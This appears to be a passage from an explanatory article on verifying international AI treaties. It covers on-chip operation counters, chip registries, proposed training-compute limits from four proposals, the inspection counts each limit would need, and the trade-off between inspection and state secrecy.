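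Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip keeps one total, B reports 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, each chip keeps a list of the chips whose work could have influenced its data, with a separate count of operations for each. The list travels with the data. When chip A receives chip B's result, it finds an entry for itself in B's list and keeps the higher of that count and its own instead of adding them. A's list then contains 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

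The finished model would come with a signed certificate of the counts. Data from outside the cluster needs separate treatment, because producing it may have used earlier computation. An auditor could confirm its source, or the system could hold it back for a time.

The certificate would prove an upper limit on the compute that could have contributed to a model, which is a different quantity from the one the EU regulates. If a teacher model's outputs arrived with their list attached, the student's total would include the teacher's training, which the European Commission excludes. The hypothetical model that came to 11.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the Commission's annex would come to about 24 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the counter. The counter could also miss some work whose results never reached another chip, such as failed attempts at generating training data. A treaty that relied on such counters would have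 to define its limit to match what they count.

The counter is still a design. Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters for operations, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they exist for debugging and aren't secure enough for a treaty. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years before chips with built-in counters could replace older ones in frontier development. A separate device added to existing chips would be faster to deploy but probably easier to detach.

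### What exists and what is only a design

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms. Koopmanschap and Barten instead record which mechanisms appear in each of eight proposals for international agreements. Their figures in the last two rows of the next table cover the broader categories of cryptographic proof of training and on-chip verification.

| Mechanism | What someone records | Who checks it | What it can prove | Readiness | Proposals that include it |
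|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers and condition of chips | Inspectors | That declared chips are where the state says | Usable now | 7 of 8 |
| Chip registry | Owner and location of every chip | An international body | Total declared capacity | Needs engineering but no new research | 7 of 8 |
| Saved weights and training records | Hashes on the chip, full records with the owner | Inspectors and a trusted cluster | The size and content of a declared run | Needs research | 4 of 8 |
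| Operation counter | Operations by each chip, passed on with the data | A processor beside the chip, with inspections for tampering | An upper limit on the compute behind a model | Needs research | 4 of 8 |

Inspectors could soon have ways to verify where chips are, but ways to verify what the chips computed still need research. The H100 can already produce a signed statement about the software it is running, a feature Nvidia built to protect cloud customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this a plausible starting point, but says the feature did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs, which include all frontier training. The least mature proposal, which has no prototype, would require several governments to approve each large run with a cryptographic signature before it could start.

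Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. They expect inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work to be enough, because inspectors could shut a site down if doubts remained. A shutdown would certainly prevent a violation there, but a state would have to accept that its commercial and military computing might stop whenever inspectors were unsure.

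States could also rely on people to verify compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, all of which could start with relatively little preparation. How well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### The limits in proposed treaties

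Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits, which Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "pause button" for AI development, and Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The other two are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
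|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The thresholds for a ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000. The highest would have allowed Grok 4, while the lowest would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, which used more than three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues would monitor runs from 10²² FLOP, and a run of that size costs about $14,000 on rented H100s. Their other monitoring limit is 16 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would perform 10²² FLOP in 18 days.

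In *A Narrow Path*, the limit on speed matters more than the limit on total compute. A cluster running at 40% of the maximum permitted speed would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

Lower limits are much harder to verify. The inspection numbers in the next table are for the earlier example of a state with 100,000 H100s. The last column compares each limit with the yearly output of 2 million H100-equivalents, about what outsiders estimate for China. The last two columns assume 40% utilisation.

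| Training limit | Inspections a month for a 90% chance of finding a violation | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the limit | Limit as a share of the state's yearly compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1 | 8 years | 4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 | 10 months | 0.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 62 | 29 days | 0.04% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 627 | 3 days | 0.004% |

At the highest limit, a run twice the permitted size would occupy all 100,000 chips for months, so almost any chip would hold evidence. Each tenfold cut in the limit requires about ten times as many inspections. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the worldwide scheme would need about 1,500 inspectors instead of 150.

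The last column shows how precise compute accounting would have to be. Inspectors who compare a state's total compute with its declared work would need to account for all but 4% of the total under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, and all but 0.04% under a limit of 10²⁵. Electricity readings alone are unlikely to be precise enough, since *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that such readings constrain hidden computation only weakly.

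Undeclared sites cause the same difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. This threshold comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If the figure is about right, a site just too small to find would need years to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP but only days to break a limit of 10²⁴. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise expects inspectors to know about large clusters, with small secret data centres as the remaining gap.

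Verification would also become harder over time, because the limits would have to fall as algorithms became more efficient.

### More assurance, fewer secrets

In August 2026 the defence and foreign policy magazine War on the Rocks published an argument that better verification may make an agreement harder to reach. The article begins with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were valuable, but they also gave opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations. The treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

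The article applies this history to an imagined agreement in which the US and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Missile silos are fairly easy to verify because they are large, fixed and separate from civilian industry. Biological weapons are much harder, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. AI compute is somewhere in between, because a large cluster is easy to see but may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military at once. An inspector who checks how the cluster's chips are connected and used could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

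According to the article, solving one of these problems tends to worsen another. More inspection exposes more secrets. Restricting inspections to protect those secrets leaves some doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspection. Better AI analysis would detect more violations, but it would also extract more information from reports that look harmless. For example, a series of simple compliance statements might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. A state must also consider what a rival might learn from the same records years later with better tools.

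The article proposes a requirement it calls "filterability", which means that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The article concedes that it is still conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined state.

Several earlier designs address much of this concern. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors receive hashes and a test result, while the training record stays inside the trusted cluster. States that don't want foreign inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

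*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way for a state to check a rival's declared computing work without receiving the underlying data. A device on the data centre's outside connections hashes everything that enters or leaves, and the inspecting state receives only the hashes. An optical splitter gives the owner an identical copy of that stream, so the owner can confirm that the inspecting state received nothing else. The inspecting state later picks hashes at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to a secure facility that checks it against the declared work. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

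The design does not require either side to trust a processor supplied by the other, which matters because proving that a chip contains no hidden functions is very hard. But it still needs testing, and it assumes the two sides have found a way to secure the site physically. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

These designs protect models and data from theft better than they hide patterns of activity. Even if inspectors see only hashes and test results, they may learn how often a state trains large models and how much it relies on particular sites. Some of this disclosure is unavoidable in the agreement imagined in War on the Rocks, because the agreement is meant to warn each side about the other's large training runs.

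The states would also have to decide how much checking is enough. In the example with 100,000 chips, raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% means inspecting 124 chips a month instead of 62, which gives inspectors twice as many opportunities to learn where the chips are and who uses them. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even a 90% chance of detection requires 627 inspections. The proposals with the lowest limits would therefore require the most access and be the hardest for a government with secret military projects to accept.

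Better privacy technology also can't create a shared interest in an agreement. A state that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to accept checks that would give its rival any warning, even if they reveal nothing else.
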